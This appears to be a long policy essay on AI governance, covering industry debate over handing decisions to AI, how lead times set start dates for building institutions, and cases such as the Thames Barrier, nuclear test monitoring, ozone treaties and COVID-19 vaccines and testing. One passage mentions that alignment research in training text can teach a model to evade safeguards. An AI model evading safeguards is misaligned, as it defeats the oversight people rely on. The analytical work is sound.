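In November 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies argued in public about whether people should always keep the right to decide. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that many people at Anthropic think humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. They argue that once AI is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control would be irrational and perhaps unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive less if statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers.

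Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman also said that people should have agency over the future. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as writing that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". Axios stood by Mills's report, which it had published.

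In *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei calls letting AI govern "a terrible idea" but describes his view of letting it complete a task, such as designing a cancer drug, as mixed. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products, and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, agreed with him. The stated positions are therefore closer than the argument suggested.

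The remaining disagreement is over whether making better decisions gives anyone the right to make them. The comparison with self-driving cars works because nearly everyone wants fewer road deaths, so statistics can show which driver is better. Dividing up the asteroids has no similar test, because people disagree about what a good division would be. Amodei has said that even when a question has a measurable answer, people will often want to stay in charge although they decide worse than AI would. That would give up some accuracy for legitimacy, and people who care mainly about outcomes will want to know how much accuracy.

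Some people in the AI industry think they have no say in whether AI ends up in charge. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, says that AI researchers largely expect AI to end up running companies and governments. He thinks they expect this because it seems inevitable to them, whether or not they approve of it (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee at a large AI company who spoke of AI rule with resignation, as if someone else had already decided it. If enough people in the industry think this way, they may bring about AI rule by default, even though few of them would have chosen it.

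In an interview that Lovely quotes, Amodei said his own preferred alternative, some kind of joint oversight by democratic governments, "would be the work of years". Until that oversight exists, companies will keep making many of the decisions.

### Power, intelligence and ready-made answers

Raw power is one of three things easily mistaken for the capacity to decide well. A company with the only mining fleet in space could impose its own division of the asteroids for as long as nobody could challenge it. Power can therefore partly substitute for legitimacy, but it gives the company no reason to choose a good division. A decision-making body still needs some power, whatever its other strengths, because otherwise a determined loser can ignore its decisions.

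Intelligence is another part of the capacity to decide well. A superintelligent adviser could supply most of the expertise, but not a recognised right to rule. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. Officials might then keep the formal authority to sign every decision without knowing whether they should.

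A government that already has an answer still needs to be able to revise it. Watney writes that two or three years ago, AI safety researchers generally favoured including alignment research in training text, to help models understand what people wanted of them. The emerging view is now that it should be left out, because it can also teach a model how to evade safeguards. A government that had made the original advice compulsory would now be requiring companies to follow bad advice. To correct this, it would need experts who noticed the change and a rule they could amend.

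### Whether the weakest part sets the limit

Watney describes an "O-ring" problem in AI policy, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Failure in one area can undo progress in others. For example, companies might be ready to cooperate on safety but hold back because they are unsure whether antitrust law allows it. A scandal over how the government used AI could turn people against expanding its capacity for years afterward.

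Suppose that a later decision succeeds only if all four parts work, and that each part has some chance of working when needed. If the parts fail independently, *q* is the product of the four chances. If they tend to fail together, *q* is higher, but it can't exceed the chance that the least reliable part works.

| Chance that each part works | *q* if failures are unrelated | Highest possible *q* |
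|---|---|---|
| All four at 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.8 |
| Three at 0.9, one at 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.3 |
| Three at 1, one at 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Three at 0.9, one at 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.6 |

In the original worked example, waiting was better only if *q* was above 0.5. Four parts that each have an 80% chance of working would fall short of that if their failures were unrelated. In the second row of the table, making the three strong parts perfect would raise *q* by 0.08, while doubling the weak one's chance of working would raise it by 0.22. Watney thinks good outcomes in different policy areas tend to go together because they rely on the same underlying institutions. If the same is true of the four parts, the actual figures will be closer to the last column.

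Real institutions can compensate for a weakness in more ways than this model allows. If an agency has too few experts, transparency rules let outsiders do part of the analysis. A widely trusted body may persuade companies to comply when it has no legal power over them. An agency with the authority to demand reports gains information, and its staff gain expertise by reading them. But expertise is a poor substitute for authority or legitimacy. The imaginary consortium already had excellent standards, and better ones would not have helped it deal with a company that refused to comply.

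The programme in *Radical Optionality* builds some parts of this capacity more than others. Reporting rules and whistleblower protection supply information, hiring supplies expertise, and model testing supplies some of both. Updatable definitions keep authority useful. None of these measures does much to build legitimacy directly. For that, Winter and Bullock rely mainly on oversight by elected politicians, and argue that a prepared government will have more time to choose democratically. They also acknowledge that speed and public consent can conflict, for example when an agency skips the usual period for public comment. A government that adopted all their measures might therefore find that legitimacy was its weakest part. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, makes a different criticism, calling measures that only preserve options "not enough".

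### When creating an institution settles part of the question

A government often cannot create an institution without influencing what it decides, which makes the distinction between deferring a decision and deferring the capacity to make it less clear. The European Union's AI Act leaves regulators largely free to decide which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk, but it requires them to regulate models, when they might have preferred to regulate the companies that make them. As a result, Winter and Bullock note, it is often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one that must meet all the requirements again.

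The choice of members can matter more. If every country had one vote in a body that allocated resources in space, poorer countries could outvote the few that can reach the asteroids. If votes depended on launch capacity, those few would control the result. Either way, the founders would have largely decided who got the resources.

A body's mandate can have the same effect. Lovely complains that AI companies ask the public how to adjust advanced AI but never whether to build it. A regulator that could set safety conditions for superintelligence but not forbid it would have the same limitation.

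Founders can reduce the problem by giving a new body a narrow first task and temporary members, and by setting a date to review both. This may not be enough, because the first members will probably influence the review. Australia's interim voting rules, for instance, determined who could elect the parliament that later replaced those rules.

There may be no neutral way to set up a decision-making body where digital minds are concerned. An all-human body would treat them from the start as things for others to decide about. Giving digital minds seats would assume that they have interests worth representing, and whoever could make the most copies might then control the votes. A government could instead appoint human advocates to speak for them without a vote. That would commit it to less than either alternative, but it would still decide, for now, that digital minds deserve to be heard but not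 to share power.

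## How lead times set the latest date for starting

A government that leaves a question for later still has to know when to start building the capacity to answer it. The decision date is the last date on which deciding still has the intended effect, and the lead time is the time from starting to build a capacity until it works. The latest start date follows by subtraction, as does the slack, which is the time left before that date:

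latest start date = decision date − lead time

slack = latest start date − today

Suppose a body must be ready to rule on asteroid claims in 15 years and would take 12 years to set up. The latest start date is three years away. If the founding treaty turns out to need four more years of negotiation than planned, setup will take 16 years, and the governments involved are already a year late even though the decision is 15 years off. They could try to build the body faster, accept a weaker one, or push back the decision date, for instance by agreeing to a temporary ban on mining.

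An institution's lead time depends on which parts have to wait for others. For example, a legislature might need one year to grant a new agency its powers, after which the agency might need three years to hire staff and eight years of deciding cases to earn the public's trust. If the agency can hire and earn trust at the same time, the lead time is nine years, and hiring twice as fast would not shorten it.

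### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

Officials often have to calculate the latest date for a decision by subtracting the time needed to carry it out from the date when results must be in place. One example is the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river in east London that has protected the city from storm tides since the early 1980s. According to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, it will probably stop giving enough protection in about 2070. The agency, which runs the barrier, has seven options for what to do then, including upgrading the barrier, creating areas to store floodwater, and building a new barrier downstream. It intends to choose by 2040 because design and construction take so long.

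The original plan, published in 2012, allowed until 2050 to choose a new defence. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* explains that the deadline moved to 2040 to leave enough time for planning and approval before construction. The new defence still has to be working by 2070, but the agency now allows 30 years between choosing it and switching it on, instead of 20. It also raised its estimate of how long it takes to plan higher walls downstream of the barrier, from 5 years to between 10 and 15. Those walls are still due by 2040, so planning has to begin five to ten years earlier than the agency once thought.

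Experienced engineers had therefore underestimated lead times for a kind of project their country had already completed. The history of the existing barrier suggests that much of the lead time comes before construction. Pressure to build it followed a catastrophic flood in 1953. Officials chose the site in the late 1960s, work began in 1974, and the barrier opened ten years later (The Greenwich Wire, 2026). Two thirds of the 31 years between the flood and the opening had passed before work began.

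In 2012 the Environment Agency favoured two of the options, upgrading the existing barrier and building a new one at Long Reach. A later economic review found that the costs and benefits of the options were much closer together, so the agency decided to keep all of them open. If it had committed early to either favourite, it would have relied on an advantage that later mostly disappeared.

The Environment Agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary (outcomes)* lists dozens of steps to take before and after the decision. Some keep the decision open by preserving options or by keeping the existing barrier in service long enough. Others build the capacity to decide well.

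| Step | Planned date | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain the existing barrier and walls | Continuing | Preserves the decision |
| Stop closing the barrier for smaller river floods | 2035 | Preserves the decision |
| Raise the walls upstream of the barrier | 2050 | Preserves the decision |
| Plan how to secure land for every option | 2030 | Preserves the decision |
| Draw up a roadmap for choosing, and a way to pay | 2025 | Builds capacity |
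| Find and fill gaps in staff and skills | No fixed date | Builds capacity |
| Review the options and update the environmental assessment | 2030 | Builds capacity |
| Improve tidal forecasts | 2030 | Both |

Keeping a decision open takes work, such as securing land. Demand for riverside land is high, and a housing estate on the wrong site could rule out a barrier there. Until the Environment Agency chooses an option, it needs rights to the land for all of them, including land it will never use and that other people could have built on. But holding land doesn't help officials compare the options or pay for the one they prefer.

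Better tidal forecasts reduce wear on the barrier because the agency closes it less often as a precaution. The flood-storage option would also need more reliable forecasts than the agency has now.

The agency reviews sea level and other indicators every five years and updates the whole plan at least every ten. Its deadlines depend on physical limits. The *APSP Fact sheet 4 Options Thresholds* (2021) sets one limit at an average of 50 barrier closures a year, because more would leave too little time for maintenance. A tool described by Brand and Haigh simulates how often the barrier would have to close under different assumptions about tides, storm surges and forecasting. If the sea rises faster than expected, the agency can bring a deadline forward without changing how high the walls must be.

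In August 2026 the decision date may have moved again. The Greenwich Wire, citing the Financial Times, reported that senior officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because its gates were closing more often than expected. A new barrier could take up to 30 years to build and cost at least £20 billion. The official date is still 2070, and the agency said publicly only that it was assessing options for upgrading or replacing the barrier.

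If the officials are right and construction takes the full 30 years, the choice was due between 2020 and 2030. Several of the capacity-building steps in the table would then finish no earlier than the year the decision was due. The preserving steps are also under strain. Rosanes reports in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that closures could reach 50 a year by 2035, 15 years before the deadline for raising the upstream walls. Some people inside the agency also doubt that the walls can be raised, because so many landowners would have to cooperate. The options remain open, so the government could still choose early if it had to, but with less preparation than it had planned.

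### Why the nearest deadline should not always come first

A government that needs to build several capacities may not have enough people to start them all at once. Starting with the capacity for whichever question is due soonest can be a mistake.

Suppose a single team must set up two bodies, one to answer question A, due in year 8, and one to answer question B, due in year 4. Each body takes the team one year to set up. The body for A then needs seven years to gain experience and trust, which it can do without further help from the team, and the body for B needs one year.

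| Order of work | B is ready (due in year 4) | A is ready (due in year 8) |
|---|---|---|
| B, then A | Year 2 | Year 9, one year late |
| A, then B | Year 3 | Year 8 |

B has the earlier deadline, but its latest start date is year 2, while A's is today. If the team begins with B, it will finish B two years early and A late.

When every set-up takes the same time, starting them in order of their latest start dates, earliest first, minimizes the worst delay. Operations researchers call this Jackson's rule and prove it by swapping neighbouring set-ups in the order. A capacity's delay is its actual start date minus its latest start date, which is also how late it will be ready. A negative delay means it will be early.

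Suppose each set-up takes time *p*, and X and Y have latest start dates *x* and *y*, with *x* earlier than *y*. The team nevertheless plans to start Y at time *t* and X straight afterwards.

- In the planned order, Y's delay is *t* − *y* and X's is *t* + *p* − *x*. X has the larger delay.
- After a swap, X's delay is *t* − *x* and Y's is *t* + *p* − *y*.

Both delays after the swap are smaller than *t* + *p* − *x*, because X starts sooner than before, and Y, which now starts when X would have, has a later latest start date. The two set-ups take 2*p* in either order, so nothing else on the list moves. The swap therefore cannot increase the worst delay. Any list that is out of order contains such a pair of neighbours. Swapping these pairs until none is left puts the list in order of latest start date without increasing the worst delay, so no other order has a smaller worst delay.

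If set-up times differ, the team should order the set-ups by the latest date for *finishing* each one. For example, one set-up might take four years and have to be finished by year 4, while another takes one year and has to be finished by year 2. The long one has to start sooner to meet its deadline, but doing it first makes the short one three years late, whereas doing the short one first makes the long one only one year late.

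Minimising the worst delay is also not always the right aim. Suppose a team must set up three capacities, each taking a year, and the latest start date is today for two of them and a year from now for the third. Jackson's rule makes two of them a year late. If the team leaves one of the urgent pair until last, that one is two years late and the others are on time. Two short delays may be better for a regulator that can still tighten rules after a slow start. For a treaty conference that meets once in a generation, arriving a year late may be as bad as arriving two years late, so it would make sense to let one capacity be very late to keep the others on time. A second team would avoid the choice in the A and B example, and might cost little compared with getting either question wrong.

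### When the decision date is uncertain

Every deadline so far in this section has been known, but nobody knows when, or whether, an intelligence explosion would force a particular decision. The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from a forecast.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the decision date comes within 1.5 years and a 10% chance that it is more than 15 years away. Suppose also that it has a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the time until then follows a bell curve. The median is 4.7 years. If a capacity will be ready *T* years from today, the chance that it is ready in time is

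Φ((1.557 − ln *T*) / 0.898),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. *T* is the lead time plus any wait before starting.

| Lead time | Chance of being ready in time if work starts now | Chance if work starts in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 96% | 69% |
| 2 years | 83% | 57% |
| 4 years | 57% | 40% |
| 8 years | 28% | 20% |

A planner who treated the median as a firm deadline would think a four-year capacity had about nine months of slack, but using that slack would cut the chance of being ready in time to 50%. The average date is later, at 7.1 years, because the distribution has a long tail. A planner who used the average would see three years of slack, but waiting that long to start would leave only about a one-in-three chance of being ready in time. Henry's warning about replacing uncertain quantities with their averages also applies to dates.

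The chance of being ready in time also limits *q*, the probability that later deciders can use what they learn. In the original worked example, waiting was better than choosing now only if *q* was above 0.5. If the government starts building the four-year capacity today, and the capacity works well four times in five once it is ready, *q* is about 0.46. If the government starts in two years, *q* cannot exceed 0.40 however well the capacity works. So, on these numbers, a government should choose now if it can. If it can't, it should start building at once, since it has to wait anyway and every increase in *q* helps.

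The table also shows that starting with whatever takes longest is not always best. Postponing the eight-year capacity by two years lowers its chance of being ready in time by 8 percentage points, because it would probably have been too late anyway. The same delay lowers the two-year capacity's chance by about 26 points. If both questions had the same uncertain date, and the team could start only one capacity now and the other in two years, it would expect to have more capacities ready in time by starting with the two-year one.

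Warnings can reverse this advice. If a reliable sign always appeared two years before the decision date, the government could wait for it before starting on the two-year capacity and still finish in time. Work on the eight-year capacity would have to begin long before the sign appeared. Governments should therefore be more willing to postpone capacities that are quick to build when they have good reason to expect a warning. Timing can still be uncertain, even with good monitoring. On the Thames, where gauges track a slowly rising sea, the officials' dates now differ from the published plan's by 10 to 20 years.

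### What investment models say about waiting

A government might also build a capacity and never need it, so waiting to build has option value, just as waiting to decide can. Economists who have studied the equivalent problem for firms disagree about how a long construction time affects the case for waiting.

The widget factory in Pindyck's earlier example began producing as soon as the firm paid for it. *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* (Majd and Pindyck, 1985) models a factory that costs $6 million, of which the firm can spend at most $1 million a year. The factory earns nothing until it is complete, and the value of a finished factory rises and falls unpredictably in the meantime. The firm can stop building and restart whenever it likes at no extra cost, so each year's spending buys the option to continue.

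In Majd and Pindyck's main case, a firm with $5 million still to spend should continue only if a finished factory would be worth at least $9.49 million today. If the firm had to commit to finishing, it would break even at about $6.4 million. The gap is the value of being able to hold off, and it widens as uncertainty grows. They conclude that uncertainty discourages investment more when construction takes a long time.

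They also find that a higher cost of delay has two opposing effects on the decision to build. If a finished factory earns more each year, the firm loses more by putting off the work, which is a reason to build sooner. But it also goes without those earnings during construction, which makes the project less attractive. If the firm could build instantly, only the first effect would matter.

Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000), in *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, reach a different conclusion about long lags. They model a firm, similar to an electricity company, that has to meet uncertain demand. It pays a penalty for each unit of demand it cannot meet and a smaller cost for idle equipment. When a plant takes one year to build, greater uncertainty makes the company wait longer and then build a bigger plant. Uncertainty matters much less when a plant takes eight years, and with plausible numbers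 its effect reverses, so the company builds slightly earlier and on a smaller scale. In a special case, with a long enough lag and no discounting of future costs, the best plan is the same as if demand were certain.

Bar-Ilan and Strange had published a similar result about timing in 1996, using a more standard model. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, modified that model and found that uncertainty reduces investment when the lag is short. An earlier version of the paper, *Lags, Convexity and the Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, found that when the lag is long, the profit level that triggers investment first rises with uncertainty, which discourages investment, and then falls, which encourages it. The longer the lag, the wider the range over which more uncertainty means more investment.

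Waiting for news is most useful to a firm that can act on it quickly. If an electricity company waits for shortages before ordering a plant that takes eight years to build, the shortages will last eight years, and demand may have changed again by the time the plant opens. In Majd and Pindyck's model, a firm that waits loses earnings but faces no penalty for being unprepared, and it can abandon a half-finished factory if the news is bad. The electricity company pays for its plant up front and is penalised for shortages. These different assumptions probably explain much of the disagreement.

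Evidence from real firms does not settle which kind of model is right about projects with long lags. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (1996) found that uncertainty reduced investment among American manufacturers, but both kinds of model predict this when construction is quick.

A government preparing for AI resembles the electricity company in that lacking a competent regulator in an emergency could do far more harm than having an underused one. Like Majd and Pindyck's firm, it can build in stages and stop. But if it stopped, the half-built agency would lose its best staff, much as a half-built factory can rust. Majd and Pindyck acknowledge this deterioration in factories but leave it out of their calculations.

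Building may also produce information that waiting would not. Majd and Pindyck contrast their model with one by Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in which a firm learns more at each stage about what the finished project will be worth. In that model, it can make sense to begin a project that looks likely to lose money, because the firm can stop if the early stages go badly. Testing AI models is similar, since a small testing team would learn how hard the work is and what a larger agency would need.

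A government can start the early stages now if they are slow but cheap, and hold back the expensive ones until it knows more. The Environment Agency is doing roughly this on the Thames, working on land and forecasts now and leaving the £20 billion or more of construction until it has chosen what to build.

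## How long institutions have taken to build outside AI

Working out the latest date to start building an institution requires an estimate of how long it will take to build. For an institution that has never existed, the only evidence is how long others took. The best-known estimates are for whole states. *Lessons from National and International Responses*, part of the World Bank's World Development Report 2011, reports how long the 20 fastest-improving countries took to reach an adequate standard of government. On average, they needed 17 years to get the military out of politics, 20 to build a working bureaucracy, 27 to bring corruption under reasonable control and 41 to establish the rule of law. Politicians and aid donors usually allow three to five years for such changes.

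### How the World Bank's figures were made

The 20-year and 41-year figures are calculations from a background paper, *Fragile States* (Pritchett and de Weijer, 2010), not times that any country in these data took. The paper took the average rating of today's fragile states, picked a "good enough" threshold, and calculated how long it would take to get from one to the other at the pace of the fastest improvers.

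For the quality of the bureaucracy, Pritchett and de Weijer used a commercial risk rating that runs from 0 to 4. The 18 fragile states averaged 1, and the threshold was 2.5, roughly the level of Kenya or Malawi. Between 1985 and 2009 the 20 fastest improvers gained about 0.075 points a year, so the time needed is

(2.5 − 1) / 0.075 = 20 years.

It would take 12 years at the speed of Guyana, the fastest improver, and 116 years at the speed of the average developing country outside the fragile group. It would never happen if the fragile states continued on their recent path, because their ratings were falling.

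| What has to improve | Years at the pace of the fastest 20 | Years at the pace of the fastest country to pass the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Military out of politics | 17 | 10 |
| Bureaucratic quality | 20 | 12 |
| Control of corruption | 27 | 14 or 16, depending on the ratings used |
| Government effectiveness | 36 | 13 |
| Rule of law | 41 | 17 |

The estimates depend heavily on the choice of measure and threshold. Bureaucratic quality and government effectiveness are nearly the same thing, but the estimate is 20 years for the first and 36 for the second. Lowering the threshold for bureaucratic quality to 2, the level of Bolivia or Bangladesh, would cut the estimate from 20 years to 13, and raising it to 3, the level of Malaysia or Mexico, would increase the estimate to about 27. The rule-of-law estimate is the weakest because it extrapolates a 12-year trend over 41 years. The World Bank's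 table attributes it to the 1985–2009 ratings, but Pritchett and de Weijer calculated it from a different set that covers only 1996 to 2008.

For a typical fragile state, even these figures are probably too optimistic, because some of the fastest improvers were recovering from a catastrophe. Iraq's regulatory quality improved faster than any other country's, but only from disastrous to very bad. Pritchett and de Weijer wanted to show that building institutions would take decades even at a wildly hopeful pace, and they say that none of their scenarios is a prediction.

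The World Bank's estimates are probably too long for a single agency in a rich country, because its founders can use courts, universities and a civil service that already work. The World Bank similarly notes that Portugal and South Korea, which were among the fastest reformers of the twentieth century, began with high literacy and long experience of running a state. The Center for Global Development's *Results Not Receipts* goes further and argues that institutions can change much faster than the usual indicators show. The estimates are therefore a poor guide to how long Britain would need to set up an AI regulator. They matter more for the many countries that would face an intelligence explosion without a competent civil service.

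Pritchett and de Weijer warn that it is much easier to create something that looks like a police force, with ranks, uniforms and an organisation chart, than something that enforces the law. They call this isomorphic mimicry, after harmless snakes that have the colouring of venomous ones. The warning applies to rich countries as well. A new agency may open long before it can do its job.

An institution can also be ready for an easy job but not a hard one. The World Bank reports that in Kenya and Pakistan, raising the official import tariff raised the rate that customs officers actually collected, but only until the tariff reached about 60%. Above that, importers had so much to gain from bribery that higher tariffs brought in nothing more. A customs service that coped well with a 30% tariff was not ready for a 90% one, and a regulator that has only dealt with small companies may not be ready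 for large ones.

### Monitoring nuclear tests

Nuclear test monitoring is the clearest case of capacity built ahead of a decision. In 1958 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to discuss how to detect violations of a possible test ban. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) describes a British proposal from that meeting for 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land, but nobody built them. Experts met occasionally until 1973, when two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that such meetings would never lead to anything concrete. They wanted a standing group with a political mandate. In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created one, the Group of Scientific Experts, and asked it to specify a worldwide network of seismic stations, data links and data centres.

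At the time there was little or no political appetite for a treaty, according to VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017). The Group of Scientific Experts could work anyway because its mandate did not commit any government to negotiate. In its early trials, analysts read seismograms by eye and exchanged the main measurements by telex. A global trial followed in 1984. In a second global trial in 1991, participants exchanged full recordings over fast links. A third began in January 1995 with a prototype data centre in Virginia, and more than 50 countries took part.

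By then the diplomats had started substantive negotiations, which opened in January 1994 and reached a final draft from the chairman in June 1996, according to UNODA's *History of the Treaty*. Under their mandate, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, the negotiators had to take the expert group's work into account. Many of the experts later helped run the treaty's monitoring system, and the prototype centre handed over its software to a permanent centre in Vienna.

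The text took two and a half years to negotiate and drew on nearly 18 years of technical work. It is impossible to say how much time that work saved, because the Cold War had also ended. The seismologists could not produce agreement by themselves. The conference set up a test ban committee in 1982, but quarrels over its mandate held it up for years while the expert group ran its trials. But once governments were willing to negotiate, they did not first have to find out whether anyone could detect a violation.

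The work also did not have to take 18 years. Nobody was in a hurry, and the communications of the 1970s limited what the group could test. A crash programme starting in 1990 might have taken only a few years, if it could find the people.

Those people had been learning the job since before the group existed. According to a history by the Norwegian seismic institute NORSAR, Ulf Ericsson and Dahlman, who chaired the expert group one after the other, had both joined a Nordic explosion-detection committee in 1966. NORSAR nearly closed. The United States paid about 97% of its costs in its first two years, and in December 1970 the American defence research agency that provided the money announced that it would have met most of its research goals by mid-1972. One option was to dispose of the equipment and close the station permanently. The agency changed its mind in April 1972 because a test ban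 had begun to look more likely. Building capacity for a distant decision therefore depends on funders continuing to believe that the decision will come.

The permanent network has taken longer than the treaty. Its secretariat started work in March 1997, and by the end of 2025, almost 29 years later, it had certified 293 of 321 planned stations, according to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the CTBTO, the body preparing for the treaty to take effect. The network was useful long before then, and it detected every nuclear test that North Korea declared. Its lead time was 10 years or 30, depending on what one needs the network to do.

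The treaty itself is not in force. A fact sheet from the CTBTO (2026) lists 179 ratifications, but the treaty needs those of 44 named countries, and nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, have not ratified. The organisation has nearly 300 staff, a budget of about $130 million a year and excellent information, but nobody can demand an inspection on the ground until those nine ratify. Singh (2026) reports in *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* that the United States accuses China of carrying out a secret test in June 2020 in a way that muffled its seismic signal. China calls the accusation entirely unfounded. Inspectors might have settled the matter if they had arrived soon after the alleged test.

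### The ozone treaties

Governments had an easier time with the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The United Nations Environment Programme adopted an international research plan in 1977, and talks on a convention began in 1982. In March 1985 the Vienna Convention committed its members to cooperate on research, monitoring and the exchange of information, but it set no limits on any chemical. Two months later, British scientists published their discovery of severe ozone loss over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons by 1999.

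The negotiators had not planned to defer the decision while building the capacity to make it, although this looks like a clear example of doing so. Some of them had wanted limits in 1985, but the United States and its allies favoured banning the chemicals in spray cans, the European Community preferred to cap production capacity, and neither side would give way. The negotiators signed what they could agree on and resolved to keep talking.

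By the time governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, they had a group of diplomats and scientists who had worked together for five years, a shared body of evidence, and a scheduled forum for further negotiation. The Vienna Convention's legal provisions did not produce the agreement, since they only came into force a year later, in September 1988.

The protocol's drafters also prepared for later decisions by providing for expert reviews at least every four years and allowing a large majority of members to tighten existing limits for everyone without new ratifications. Within five years, the members had agreed to replace the halving with a complete phase-out in industrial countries by 1996.

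The same design has worked less well for climate change. In 1992 governments adopted a framework convention that again put cooperation first and left binding limits for later, and they agreed on those limits in Kyoto in 1997. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have still risen by more than half since 1992. Fossil fuels powered most of the world economy, whereas chlorofluorocarbons came from a few companies, some of which expected to profit from substitutes. Preparation sped up the decision on ozone, but it probably could not have overcome opposition as large as that on climate.

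### Vaccine factories before vaccines

A drug company normally waits for good trial results before it pays for large-scale production. In 2020 waiting would have delayed Covid vaccines by months while people died, so the American government and several others paid companies to prepare production while the trials were still running. The governments expected some of the money to be wasted. Sanofi and GSK's vaccine, for example, fell about a year behind after weak early results, and Merck abandoned both of its candidates.

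American regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, in December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Pfizer paid for its own factories, but the American government had already agreed to buy $1.95 billion worth of the vaccine if it was authorised. Moderna, whose vaccine was authorised a week later, took public money for both development and production.

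Juan Camilo Castillo, Susan Athey and other economists estimated the value of this capacity in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*, published in March 2021. They put the worldwide benefit of being able to make three billion courses a year at $17.4 trillion, or about $5,800 a course, while buyers were paying between $6 and $40. The value of additional capacity, which is what matters to a government deciding whether to build more, is much lower. Capacity for another billion courses a year would have brought widespread vaccination forward by more than four months and was worth between $576 and $989 a course.

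Capacity can be worth buying in advance even if the vaccine will probably fail. Suppose a factory can make only one vaccine, which has a one-in-five chance of working. If a course of a working vaccine is worth $576, it would be worth paying up to about $115 a course for the capacity in advance. The exact figures depend on the estimated harm from each month of the pandemic, but the benefits exceed the prices by so much that halving the estimated benefits would not change the conclusion.

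Rachel Glennerster, Christopher Snyder and Brandon Tan later considered permanent vaccine capacity for a virus not yet seen. They estimated that spending about $60 billion up front and $5 billion a year afterwards would make it possible to vaccinate 70% of the world within six months, and that the expected benefits would exceed the cost by hundreds of billions of dollars.

Funding produced results quickly here because much else was already in place. Researchers had spent decades on messenger RNA, the molecule both early vaccines rely on. After the outbreak of MERS, a related coronavirus, they had learned how to stabilise the protein that the vaccines imitate. Paying in advance did not supply skill where it was missing. The American government had paid since 2012 to have a plant in Baltimore available in a pandemic, but in 2021 its workers contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine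 large enough for about 15 million doses.

### Testing in South Korea and the United States

South Korea and the United States both confirmed their first COVID-19 cases around 20 January 2020, and on 4 February both had an officially approved test. Reuters reported that by mid-March South Korea had tested more than 290,000 people, while American laboratories had run about 60,000 tests. South Korea had done about 30 times as much testing per person.

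The difference came from how each government handled approval. In 2015 an outbreak of MERS killed 38 people in South Korea and badly damaged public confidence in the authorities. The government then changed the law to allow quick approval of unlicensed tests in an emergency, and it strengthened its disease control agency. On 27 January 2020, with only four known cases in the country, officials called about 20 companies to a meeting in Seoul, asked them for tests and promised fast approval. Several companies were soon producing kits.

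American officials relied on one test kit, made by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but many public laboratories could not use it because it contained a faulty component. University and hospital laboratories could have used their own tests, but once an emergency was declared, they needed the drug regulator's authorisation. The regulator relaxed this rule on 29 February.

The United States had plenty of money, outstanding scientists and an emergency law, but the law slowed the laboratories that could have helped. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, an expert assessment of 195 countries, had ranked the United States first for preparedness and South Korea ninth. Pritchett and de Weijer warned that institutions in fragile states can have the right form without the function, and their warning seems to apply to rich states too.

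The comparison is still only between two countries. A large outbreak in Daegu gave South Korea a pressing reason to test in late February, and the faulty component was partly bad luck. South Korea had also suffered from MERS, which may have made it quicker to take the new virus seriously, regardless of its laws.

### What made the fast cases fast

| Case | The fast part | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
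| Test-ban treaty | Two and a half years of negotiation | An expert group at work since 1976 |
| Ozone limits | Two and a half years from convention to protocol | A research plan from 1977 and talks from 1982 |
| COVID-19 vaccines | Eleven months from genome to authorisation | Decades of research on messenger RNA, and work on MERS |
| South Korean testing | About two weeks from first case to approved test | Nearly five years of reform after MERS |

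Money was decisive only for the vaccines, where governments were buying something that companies already knew how to make. Emergency law helped in South Korea but hindered the response in the United States. Experienced people mattered in all four cases, and each involved a long period of groundwork. South Korea took nearly five years to build the capacity to test for COVID-19 and two weeks to use it, so a planner who read only the middle column would badly underestimate the lead time.

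However, almost any success has groundwork behind it if one looks back far enough, and so do many failures, including the American tests, which followed decades of excellent virology. Comparing the two countries suggests that South Korea did better because it had prepared for the specific step that would hold everything up, getting tests from private companies into use. The seismologists had likewise rehearsed the exchange of data between countries, on which the treaty would depend.

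The cases are also famous because they turned out well, so they cannot show how often early preparation works. If governments had set up 50 expert groups in the 1970s to prepare for treaties, and only the seismologists' treaty had been agreed, the seismologists would be just as well known today and few people would have heard of the other 49 groups. The monitoring posts proposed in 1958 are an example of such a failure. The timings are probably skewed too, since people talk more often about vaccines that arrived in eleven months than about ones that took fifteen years.

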